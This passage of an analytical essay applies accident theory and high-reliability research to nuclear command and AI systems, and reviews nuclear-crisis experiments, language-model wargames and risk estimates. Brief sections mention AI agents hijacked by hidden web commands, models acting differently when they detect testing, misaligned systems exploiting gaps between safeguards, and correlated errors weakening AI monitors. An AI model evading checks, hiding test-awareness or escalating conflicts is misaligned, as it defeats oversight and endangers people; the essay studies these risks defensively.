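The researchers found that these organisations had several features in common. Their leaders put safety first and said so consistently. The organisations had backups for people as well as equipment. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. They trained constantly, and because learning from real disasters would have done too much harm, they used simulations and stories of past mistakes instead.

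Weick offered a way around Perrow's dilemma. If an organisation trains its members thoroughly in the same culture, it can let them act on their own and still expect them to do what their superiors would want. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on deck may call off a landing.

The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises a book of practical advice that Weick later wrote with Kathleen Sutcliffe. Weick and Sutcliffe recommend taking faint signs of trouble seriously and distrusting simple explanations for them. The essay's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle during launch, and senior NASA managers dismissed the evidence because debris had struck earlier flights without causing a disaster.

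Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), a group of engineers at MIT, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the high-reliability school studied the wrong organisations. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. These cases therefore fit Perrow's theory, which predicts that loosely coupled systems can be safe. The carriers also faced little conflict between safety and other goals, since they were on exercises and could stop flying in bad weather.

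They also point out that the organisations in these studies knew nearly everything about their own technology, whereas NASA did not. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 critical components, and at any one time it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. This seriously limits what an organisation can learn from aircraft carriers if it only partly understands its own technology.

But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic as well. He assumed that engineers make a system safer mainly by adding backups, which also makes it more complex. Engineers can often remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts instead.

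### Sagan's test

Sagan's *The limits of safety* (1993) tested the two theories on American nuclear forces. The system was complex and tightly coupled but had never caused an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion, so it looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. Because both theories predict that such disasters are rare, their absence could not show which was right. Sagan therefore searched declassified records for near-accidents and examined what had caused them and what the military had learned.

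| | High-reliability school expects | Perrow expects | Sagan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other aims | Safety often lost out to group interests and pressure to perform |
| Backups | They make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking | Some hid shared faults or created new dangers |
| Training | Practice and discipline produce the right reactions | Nobody can train for events that nobody has imagined | Training was often ineffective |
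| Learning | Accidents and near misses lead to improvements | Blame and self-interest distort the reports | Misunderstanding, politics and cover-ups limited the lessons |

The bomber that circled over Thule was a dangerous backup because its crash could have been mistaken for the attack it was there to confirm. The filler message that NORAD sent to test its lines likewise became the source of the false alarms of June 1980. The record of learning is mixed. Test data contributed to false warnings in both 1962 and 1979, but there is no public record of the same failure since NORAD's repairs.

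Sagan sided with Perrow, but he blamed limits that any organisation would face rather than military incompetence. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the organisations performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. Perrow credited him with improving the theory by showing how much the separate interests of military units had interfered with safety.

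Much of this evidence could also support the high-reliability school. The officer who stopped the fighters at Volk Field in 1962 used his own judgement on the spot, as that school recommends. La Porte also replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said his group had described how some organisations achieve excellent records, but had never claimed that others could prevent every accident by copying them. If he is right, the two schools disagree less about the facts than about whether an excellent record is good enough when a single failure could kill millions.

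### Whether any evidence could refute Perrow

Perrow's theory seems impossible to disprove, because an accident confirms it and a long period without one can always be attributed to luck. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without accidents cannot logically rule out a future one. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow defined his concepts so poorly that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few in any case.

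Perrow did not count most of the famous disasters as normal accidents. He thought the Challenger shuttle explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all came from large, avoidable mistakes. In his Montreal Review article *Normal Accidents*, he added Fukushima to the list, because he held that a normal accident happens only where everyone is trying very hard to be safe. These exclusions protect the theory from some bad counterexamples, but they also mean that several of the worst industrial disasters of the past fifty years don't directly support it.

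Sagan's research provides a good answer to the criticism that the theory cannot be tested. The theory makes predictions about near-accidents, and the archives could have contradicted them by showing that backups rarely caused trouble and that problems stayed fixed once somebody had found them.

Perrow argued that catastrophes are rare because many things have to go wrong together. The Bhopal leak killed thousands because a large amount of toxic gas escaped near a crowded population that had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly in the same conditions. On this view, researchers should count releases, because the number of catastrophes depends heavily on the wind and who lives nearby. Perrow also cited a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported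 his theory.

Perrow accepted evidence against his view. Many people feared that computers would fail together when the year 2000 began. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

These answers make the theory testable as an account of which systems have more accidents, and why. They don't support the claim that an accident is inevitable within any period that matters. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has an even chance of happening within 69 years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the chance over 69 years is 0.7 percent, although both accidents are certain to happen eventually. Perrow's theory doesn't give the yearly chance, which people need to know to decide whether they can live with a technology. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*,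 notes that the core arguments between the schools have hardly changed.

### How backups can make a system less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons that apply to backups in general. To illustrate them, suppose an inspector misses one dangerous fault in 100. If a second inspector misses faults at the same rate, and independently of the first, the two together should miss only one in 10,000.

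Shared causes can remove most of that benefit. If a tenth of the first inspector's misses have a cause that makes the second miss them too, such as a misleading manual, then both will miss about one fault in 900. A third inspector who relies on the same manual would only improve this to about one in 1,000. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Adding guards also carries another risk, because each new recruit might help the thieves.

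People may also do less when they know that somebody else is checking. In the example, two inspectors who each miss more than one fault in ten together miss more faults than a single careful one. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the helicopters were, but reported only that he could see two. Carroll (2004) explains in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that each pilot assumed the other had identified them.

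Finally, an organisation that feels protected may take more risks. A backup that halves the danger of each operation does no good if managers then accept conditions twice as dangerous. NASA launched Challenger in unusually cold weather in 1986 partly because its booster joints had a second rubber seal, but the two seals failed together. Sagan saw a similar danger in helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer. In *More Will Be Worse*, he favoured sharing technology that improved only safety and security, but warned that broader help could backfire, depending on what it led those states to believe. Matheny's "permissive action link for AI" carries the same risk, because a rival that trusted it too much might deploy systems it would otherwise have held back.

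None of this shows that backups are usually harmful. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that extra guards might still bring a large benefit, and that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Sagan accepts this. The practical lesson is to choose backups that are likely to fail for different reasons, and to check whether people become careless once they have them.

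### From nuclear command to AI developers

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI policy in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". He argued that AI systems are especially prone to such accidents because they are opaque and can interact quickly in unexpected ways, and because competition pushes organisations to deploy them early.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside draw on both schools. They accept that accidents are hard to avoid in complex systems, so they want AI companies to concentrate on stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes. But they also recommend many of the practices that the high-reliability school found on the carriers, including a strong safety culture and close study of near misses. They warn that these practices are not a cure-all, because people understand AI much less well than they understand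 nuclear reactors.

One of their examples is an early accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write pleasant text, using scores based on human ratings, when somebody tidying the code accidentally reversed the sign of the score. The training ran overnight without anyone stopping it. According to OpenAI's 2019 account, the human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce it. Because the sign was reversed, the raters' good work made the result worse. This is the kind of interaction Perrow described, although it was harmless and a simple check could have caught it.

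By the end of 2025, AI developers had more formal safety procedures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius found that the frameworks did not describe any structured method for identifying hazards in detail. He tried a method from Nancy Leveson, one of the MIT critics of both schools, in which analysts map who or what controls each process and consider how each control action could become unsafe. Applying it to one hypothetical case, he found causes of failure that less structured analysis might miss. This result is promising, but it does not show that the method prevents accidents.

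Sagan's warning about shared causes applies especially to companies that use one AI model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had made the models. A second model may still catch many mistakes, but a company that assumes the two models' errors are independent will overestimate how many.

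Misalignment adds a problem that neither school had to consider. Unlike a stuck valve, a capable AI system pursuing an unintended aim might look for and find a gap between two safeguards that would each stop an ordinary fault. The chance of both failing could then be far higher than any estimate based on random faults.

### Where an AI agent belongs

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. It has several of the traits on Perrow's two axes.

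| Perrow's trait | In an AI agent with tools | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One part serves several purposes (complex) | Instructions and outside data arrive as the same kind of text, so a web page can contain a hidden command | Limit the permissions of agents that read outside text |
| Indirect information (complex) | Staff rely on logs and on the agent's own explanations, which may be wrong | Record its actions separately |
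| Feedback loops (complex) | Its code and messages become input for itself and for other agents | Have people review the output before others use it |
| No time for delay (tight) | It can take many actions before anyone has read the first | Impose a waiting period on important actions |
| Few substitutes (tight) | Many services may depend on one model | Keep another model or a manual procedure ready |

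The traits in the first three rows are hard to remove, so most agents belong towards the complex end. Their coupling depends much more on how people deploy them. An agent that edits a copy of a company's software, where staff can undo any change, has plenty of slack and is closer to Perrow's university. If the company gives it a password to the live database and lets it act without approval, it moves towards the nuclear plant.

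AI developers can probably do better than Perrow would predict, because software is easier to test. Sandia could not confirm its safety figures by observing three million bomb accidents, but an AI developer can run three million simulated tasks. Engineers can replay a recorded failure exactly, change one thing and try again. They can then apply a correction to every copy the company runs, whereas the Air Force had to modify its bombs one at a time.

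Each of these advantages has a weakness. The test results apply only to situations that resemble the tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A low failure rate can also still produce many failures if the number of uses is large. At one failure per million actions, agents that took 100 million actions a day would fail 100 times a day. Most of those failures would be trivial, but trivial failures can combine into a serious accident, as they did at Three Mile Island.

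Central control also creates a shared cause of failure, because a mistaken update can reach every copy as quickly as a correction. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many machines could not start up to receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. If an AI model's weights are public, its developer cannot correct other people's copies.

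Perrow's theory therefore gives reason to expect AI accidents, especially where companies connect agents to one another and let them act without a pause. It does not show that any of these accidents will be catastrophic, because by his argument a catastrophe also requires an unlucky combination of further conditions. Developers can make that combination less likely by releasing updates to a few users first, keeping agents separate and requiring approval for irreversible actions. These measures loosen the coupling but make the agents slower and less useful. High-reliability researchers mostly studied organisations that were able to slow down, and a company racing its competitors may feel unable to do so.

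## Experiments: decisions under warning and the reading of near misses

Launch on warning depends on a president weighing evidence sensibly within a few minutes, and no president has ever had to do it. High-reliability organisations are supposed to learn from near misses, but the cases in the archives are too few and too varied to show what usually makes people learn from them. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same warning or near miss and change one detail at a time.

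### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace institute, built a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president of the United States. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran it from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped pay for it.

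A Guardian journalist went through the simulation and described it in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021). A siren sounds in the Oval Office and an officer takes the president to an underground room. A voice reports, with high confidence, that 299 Russian missiles are coming, probably for the American missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans will die. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general points to a clock showing a little under 13 minutes and warns that when it reaches zero, "we will lose our entire ICBM force".

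A military aide then lays out three options, none of which is to wait. The mildest is a strike on Russian silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. The most destructive also hits industry and the Russian leadership, and would kill 30 to 45 million. Borger asked whether the warning could be a cyberattack, and the aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike that would go ahead only after missiles had landed. Participants could therefore choose something the aide had not offered, but they had to think of it themselves.

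Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the summary of a podcast interview with Weiner, reports that only two-thirds launched, often after a warning that the alarm might be false. Riles doesn't say whether this figure covers the students, the professionals or both. Together, the two accounts probably support only the conclusion that a clear majority launched. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, which should let other researchers check the figures.

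*Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024), a talk abstract, concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming attack. The launches alone don't establish this, because someone who believed the warning, and believed that deterrence requires retaliation, could launch for consistent reasons. The participants' own accounts are better evidence. Many told the researchers that they wished they knew more but felt they had to choose anyway, and Weiner thinks some picked an option just to end the experience.

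Real presidents may not be much better prepared. Borger reports that the researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. However, participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made it easier to launch.

A more serious limit is that the simulation starts with the president already involved, a stage no known American false alarm has reached. The study suggests what could happen if a convincing false alarm reached the president, but does not estimate how likely that is.

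### What the menu leaves out

Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether omitting the option not to launch mattered. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people chose not to launch when that option was listed. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Apparently, some people who choose the mildest strike want no strike at all but don't think to ask for that. The article gives no percentages for this effect. The paper on the experiment was still an unpublished manuscript in early 2026, according to a reading list in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente).

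Adding a worse option can instead increase support for a less deadly nuclear strike. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent approved if it would kill two million. The psychologist Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, extended this work with three colleagues in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), using nearly 3,000 Americans. When respondents could choose between no strike, 100,000 deaths and two million deaths, more of them chose 100,000 deaths than when that was the only nuclear option. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect, in which a bad option makes the one beside it look reasonable.

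These respondents were ordinary citizens deciding whether to start a nuclear war, with no missiles on the way and no time limit. A president responding to a warning of attack would face a different choice, so the percentages can't be applied to that case. The menu of options could well influence a president too, because a president would have even less time to think of an alternative.

Weiner wants "do not launch" to appear as prominently as the strike options, and sees no harm in it. Unlike de-alerting, this needs no inspectors and leaves every missile ready. It still involves some of the usual trade-off between preventing accidental launch and deterring attack, because an option that makes a president less likely to launch on a false warning probably does the same for a true one. The loss to deterrence is likely to be small, since a president can already decline to fire.

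### Near misses that feel like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from failures. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission went well, some that the craft was lost, and others that a flaw had appeared and only luck had saved the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one who lost the craft.

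In another experiment, participants operated a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it through a storm. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had already come through earlier storms unharmed. That group was more willing to drive. The researchers distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. The extra information did not change the calculated risk, but it made the drive feel safer.

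Four years later, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when a near miss has the opposite effect. Their scenarios involved a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. People took more risks when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Much the same research group ran both sets of studies, so the later set extends the earlier finding but does not independently replicate it.

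Participants in the rover experiment were wrong to feel safer after a near miss because they knew the chance of failure. Outside the laboratory nobody knows that chance, so a harmless ending is some evidence of safety, though the near miss itself is also evidence of danger.

| | Sound system | Flawed system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault in a year | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a fault becomes a disaster | 1% | 20% |
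| Chance of a fault that ends harmlessly | 9.9% | 40% |

A serious fault then occurs and does no damage. Engineers who count a near miss like this as a success consider only the harmless ending, so their estimate of the probability that the system is flawed falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent. If they also considered that the fault occurred, their estimate would instead rise to about 80 percent (40 divided by 49.9).

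Harold Brown and Leonid Brezhnev disagreed in a similar way about the false alarm of November 1979. Brown was reassured that officers had recognized the attack as false within minutes, while Brezhnev was alarmed that a simulated attack had appeared on a live display at all. Both facts were relevant, but NORAD had kept no record of errors inside its computers before June 1980, so its officers could not have worked out how often such faults occurred.

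An AI developer can do better by recording what kept the harm small in each incident and whether it would be there next time. If an AI agent tries to delete a customer's database and fails, the attempt counts against the agent whatever the reason it failed. The failure is also some evidence that the developer's monitor works if the monitor stopped the agent, but it is almost worthless as evidence of safety if a password happened to have expired.

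The experiments don't show how cautious anyone should be. A company could describe every minor fault as a near-disaster and waste effort on events that will never recur. Participants were individuals reading short scenarios, whereas a developer has specialists, logs and time to investigate. Unlike the participants, it also has a product to sell, which gives it an extra reason to prefer the comforting interpretation.

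### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always accurate. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When its advice contradicted the gauges, about 65 percent followed it.

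Experience doesn't seem to stop people from acting on false warnings. Mosier's team put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false message that an engine was on fire. All of them shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed a fire. About two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had not been there.

Petrov resisted this tendency in 1983, but unlike the pilots, he at first had no instrument that could have contradicted the satellites. He doubted them partly because they were new, and he might have doubted them less if they had built up a longer record of correct readings.

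Some of that extra trust would have been justified, since a more reliable sensor provides stronger evidence, but it is easy to trust such a sensor too much. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a single alarm on a quiet day had about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, the operators would see a machine that was almost never wrong, but the chance that such an alarm was real would rise to only about 1 percent.

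American duty officers routinely dismiss possible threats, so they get more practice at doubting their machines than the students did. The laboratory results are probably a better guide to how a president would decide, because a president has seen few if any false alarms and depends on a summary from other people.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are now interested in using AI to prepare such summaries and advice. This use makes AI a direct danger in nuclear decisions, not just a subject for comparison with nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems could contribute to a war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use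 nuclear weapons, but this leaves open how much AI advice may influence that decision.

Researchers first tested language models in simulated military crises on a large scale in 2024. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from that year. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Payne thought most such tests were too short to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis.

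He had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told it was an accident.

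Each model controlled a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of times each model's side reached a given level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

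The 95% figure in the university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. It does not measure nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of actions.

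GPT-5.2's side used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The time limit resembles the pressure that vulnerable silos put on a president, but the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the scenario.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidental. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program's random accidents turned these into all-out war. Payne set how often accidents happened and how much they escalated, so the games can't show how likely accidental all-out war is in reality. The games do illustrate why accidents are more dangerous late in a crisis, when few steps remain between a mistake and all-out war.

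These results are a poor basis for predicting a real crisis. The games had winners, which gave the models a reason to press on, and the scenarios described losing in dire terms. Each model played only a few games, newer models may behave differently, and no humans played the same games for comparison. The results are more useful as a warning to a ministry that wants to use a language model as an adviser. A model that seems restrained in one test may become aggressive when the scenario changes, so the ministry would need to test it under deadlines as well as in open-ended crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

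Payne's games also leave out the officer or president who would receive the advice. The automation experiments suggest that this person would often follow it even when other evidence contradicted it, but might also stop the escalation if there were time to object. Governments may see an advantage in removing that person. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, published in 2025, suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A state that acted on this would give up the human judgement that caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

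## Probability models and expert forecasts

Experiments can show how people respond to a warning or a near miss, but not how likely a nuclear war is. Analysts have tried to estimate the yearly probability of one, because a small yearly risk can add up to a large one over a lifetime.

Suppose a standing risk has the same probability *p* every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The chance of at least one war in that time is therefore

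1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

At 0.1 percent a year, this comes to about 10 percent over a century. At 1 percent a year it comes to about 63 percent. (Simply adding up the years would give 100 percent, but that counts a century with two wars twice.)

A nuclear risk of 0.1 percent a year builds up to about 10 percent over one century, 18 percent over two and 63 percent over ten. A 10 percent chance of disaster in the transition to superintelligence would stay at 10 percent, because the transition happens only once.

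Lowering the yearly risk of nuclear war would probably delay a war but would not rule one out. If governments permanently cut the risk from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent, it would take 693 years instead of 69 for the chance of war to reach 50 percent. To keep war from becoming almost certain eventually, they would have to bring the yearly risk to zero or keep lowering it fast enough that its sum over all future years stayed finite. For example, if a 1 percent yearly risk fell steadily, halving every twenty years, the chance of war ever happening would be only about 25 percent. Abolishing nuclear weapons would bring the risk to zero only if nobody built them again, and dismantling the last weapons would carry its own dangers.

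Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, treats the future yearly risk as a constant average in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). He accepts that the risk was far higher during the Cuban missile crisis, but uses an average because nobody can tell when the next such crisis will come.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

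The simplest evidence about this average is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

At 95 percent confidence, 81 years without a nuclear war rule out a yearly chance above about 3.6 percent. The record is much less useful for distinguishing between lower values. It is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent a year as at 1 percent, although the two rates imply very different long-term risks.

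Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After *n* years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). For the 81 years counted here, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. The rule assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible at the start, which implies a 50 percent chance of war in the first year. Statisticians often use another starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives about 0.6 percent. Starting the count in 1960, when Hellman thinks there were first enough weapons for mutual deterrence, gives 1.5 percent under Laplace's rule. These choices change the estimate by more than a factor of two, and we can't tell from the record which is right.

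The bombings of 1945 don't help much either to estimate the probability of nuclear war. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculated that they suggest a rate of one nuclear war in 72 years, but dismissed this as a poor guide to the future. Only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, so it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation.

The same method provides almost no information about the risk from AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 percent. The systems also change so much from year to year that it is doubtful whether the years belong in one series. If the danger begins only with systems more capable than today's, the years without a catastrophe provide no evidence about it.

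### The anthropic shadow

A record of survival can also mislead because nobody would be alive to count the years if a nuclear war had killed everyone. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* the probability that it leaves anyone to look back on it. People who do look back should then expect to find the catastrophe in their past with probability

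*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P*, the probability of a catastrophe, is 50 percent and *Q*, the probability that humanity survives it, is 100 percent, then people alive afterward have a 50 percent chance of finding the catastrophe in their past, and the historical record is a fair guide to the risk. If *Q* is 10 percent, that chance falls to 9 percent. If *Q* is zero, nobody ever finds such a catastrophe in their past, however likely it was.

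For nuclear war the effect is probably small. One bomb on one city would leave nearly everyone else alive to record it, and even a very large war would probably leave survivors. Some versions of the argument count people instead of histories, so a war that kills half of humanity has a *Q* of 50 percent. Survivors in the example would then still find a war in their past 33 percent of the time. There have also been no small nuclear attacks since 1945. If governments had often come close to using nuclear weapons, at least a few attacks that left plenty of witnesses would probably have happened.

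The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates at all. One argument for this position is that someone in 1945 who thought the yearly risk of extinction was very high should have expected humanity to be gone by now, so humanity's survival is evidence against that estimate. Baum and colleagues do think the shadow is a reason to put the risk higher than the record suggests, but they don't say by how much. The limit of 3.6 percent is therefore fairly reliable for nuclear use in general, and less reliable for a war that would kill everyone.

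### Hellman's four steps

Because the record leaves such a wide range, analysts have tried to narrow it by breaking the path to war into steps, some of which have happened. In 2008 Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence, which covers only a war that starts with a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the analysis for non-specialists.

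| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Views of people involved in 1962 |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement |
| All four | 0.02–0.5% a year | The steps multiplied together |

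A modern nuclear power plant should have a catastrophic failure rate below 0.0001 percent a year. Using that rate, Hellman compared the risk from deterrence to the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

The first two steps provide only one useful number, which is one crisis in 50 years. Hellman multiplies three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events, so the number of events cancels out. If he had found ten events that might have caused a crisis, he would have got the same answer, since only one of the ten would have done so. A single crisis in 50 years is also very little data. At 95 percent confidence, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year.

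No nuclear war has grown out of such a crisis, so the last two steps are guesses. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in 100. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the Americans did not know at the time that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. This is a good reason to raise Bundy's estimate, but it doesn't show by how much. Using Bundy's 1 percent for the third step gives a result of 0.002 to 0.01 percent a year. If Kennedy meant the odds of full-scale war, the fourth step is unnecessary and the result could be as high as 1 percent a year, which is 500 times the low end of the range based on Bundy's estimate.

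Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. Leaving those out does lower the result, but it could still be too high if he overestimated the chance of escalation. Hellman (2022) was no more optimistic in an essay for the sixtieth anniversary of the Cuban Missile Crisis, where he put the chance that a similar crisis would end in full-scale war above 10 percent.

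Hellman now prefers a simpler argument for an overall estimate. At 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving sixty years of mutual deterrence would have been less than one in 500, so that figure is almost certainly too high. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. He therefore estimates the risk at roughly 1 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. The historical record supports the upper limit, but the lower one rests on intuition, since sixty years without a war would have had a 94 percent chance if the risk were 0.1 percent a year. Hellman reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally asked shared his intuition, but they had no better evidence than he did.

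### From a false alarm to a launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model a different route to war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because of a false alarm. They use a fault tree, which sets out the combinations of events that would make a system fail. Engineers use the same method to assess risks at nuclear power plants. In the simplest branch, the yearly rate of war is the number of serious false alarms a year, multiplied by the chance that an alarm reaches the president and by the chance that the president then launches. Other branches cover false alarms during a crisis and nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country.

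Nearly all the model's inputs were uncertain, so each had a range of possible values, and the model ran 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. One version assumed that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and the other that they would believe one only during a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders might launch only in a crisis |
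|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both keep forces off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

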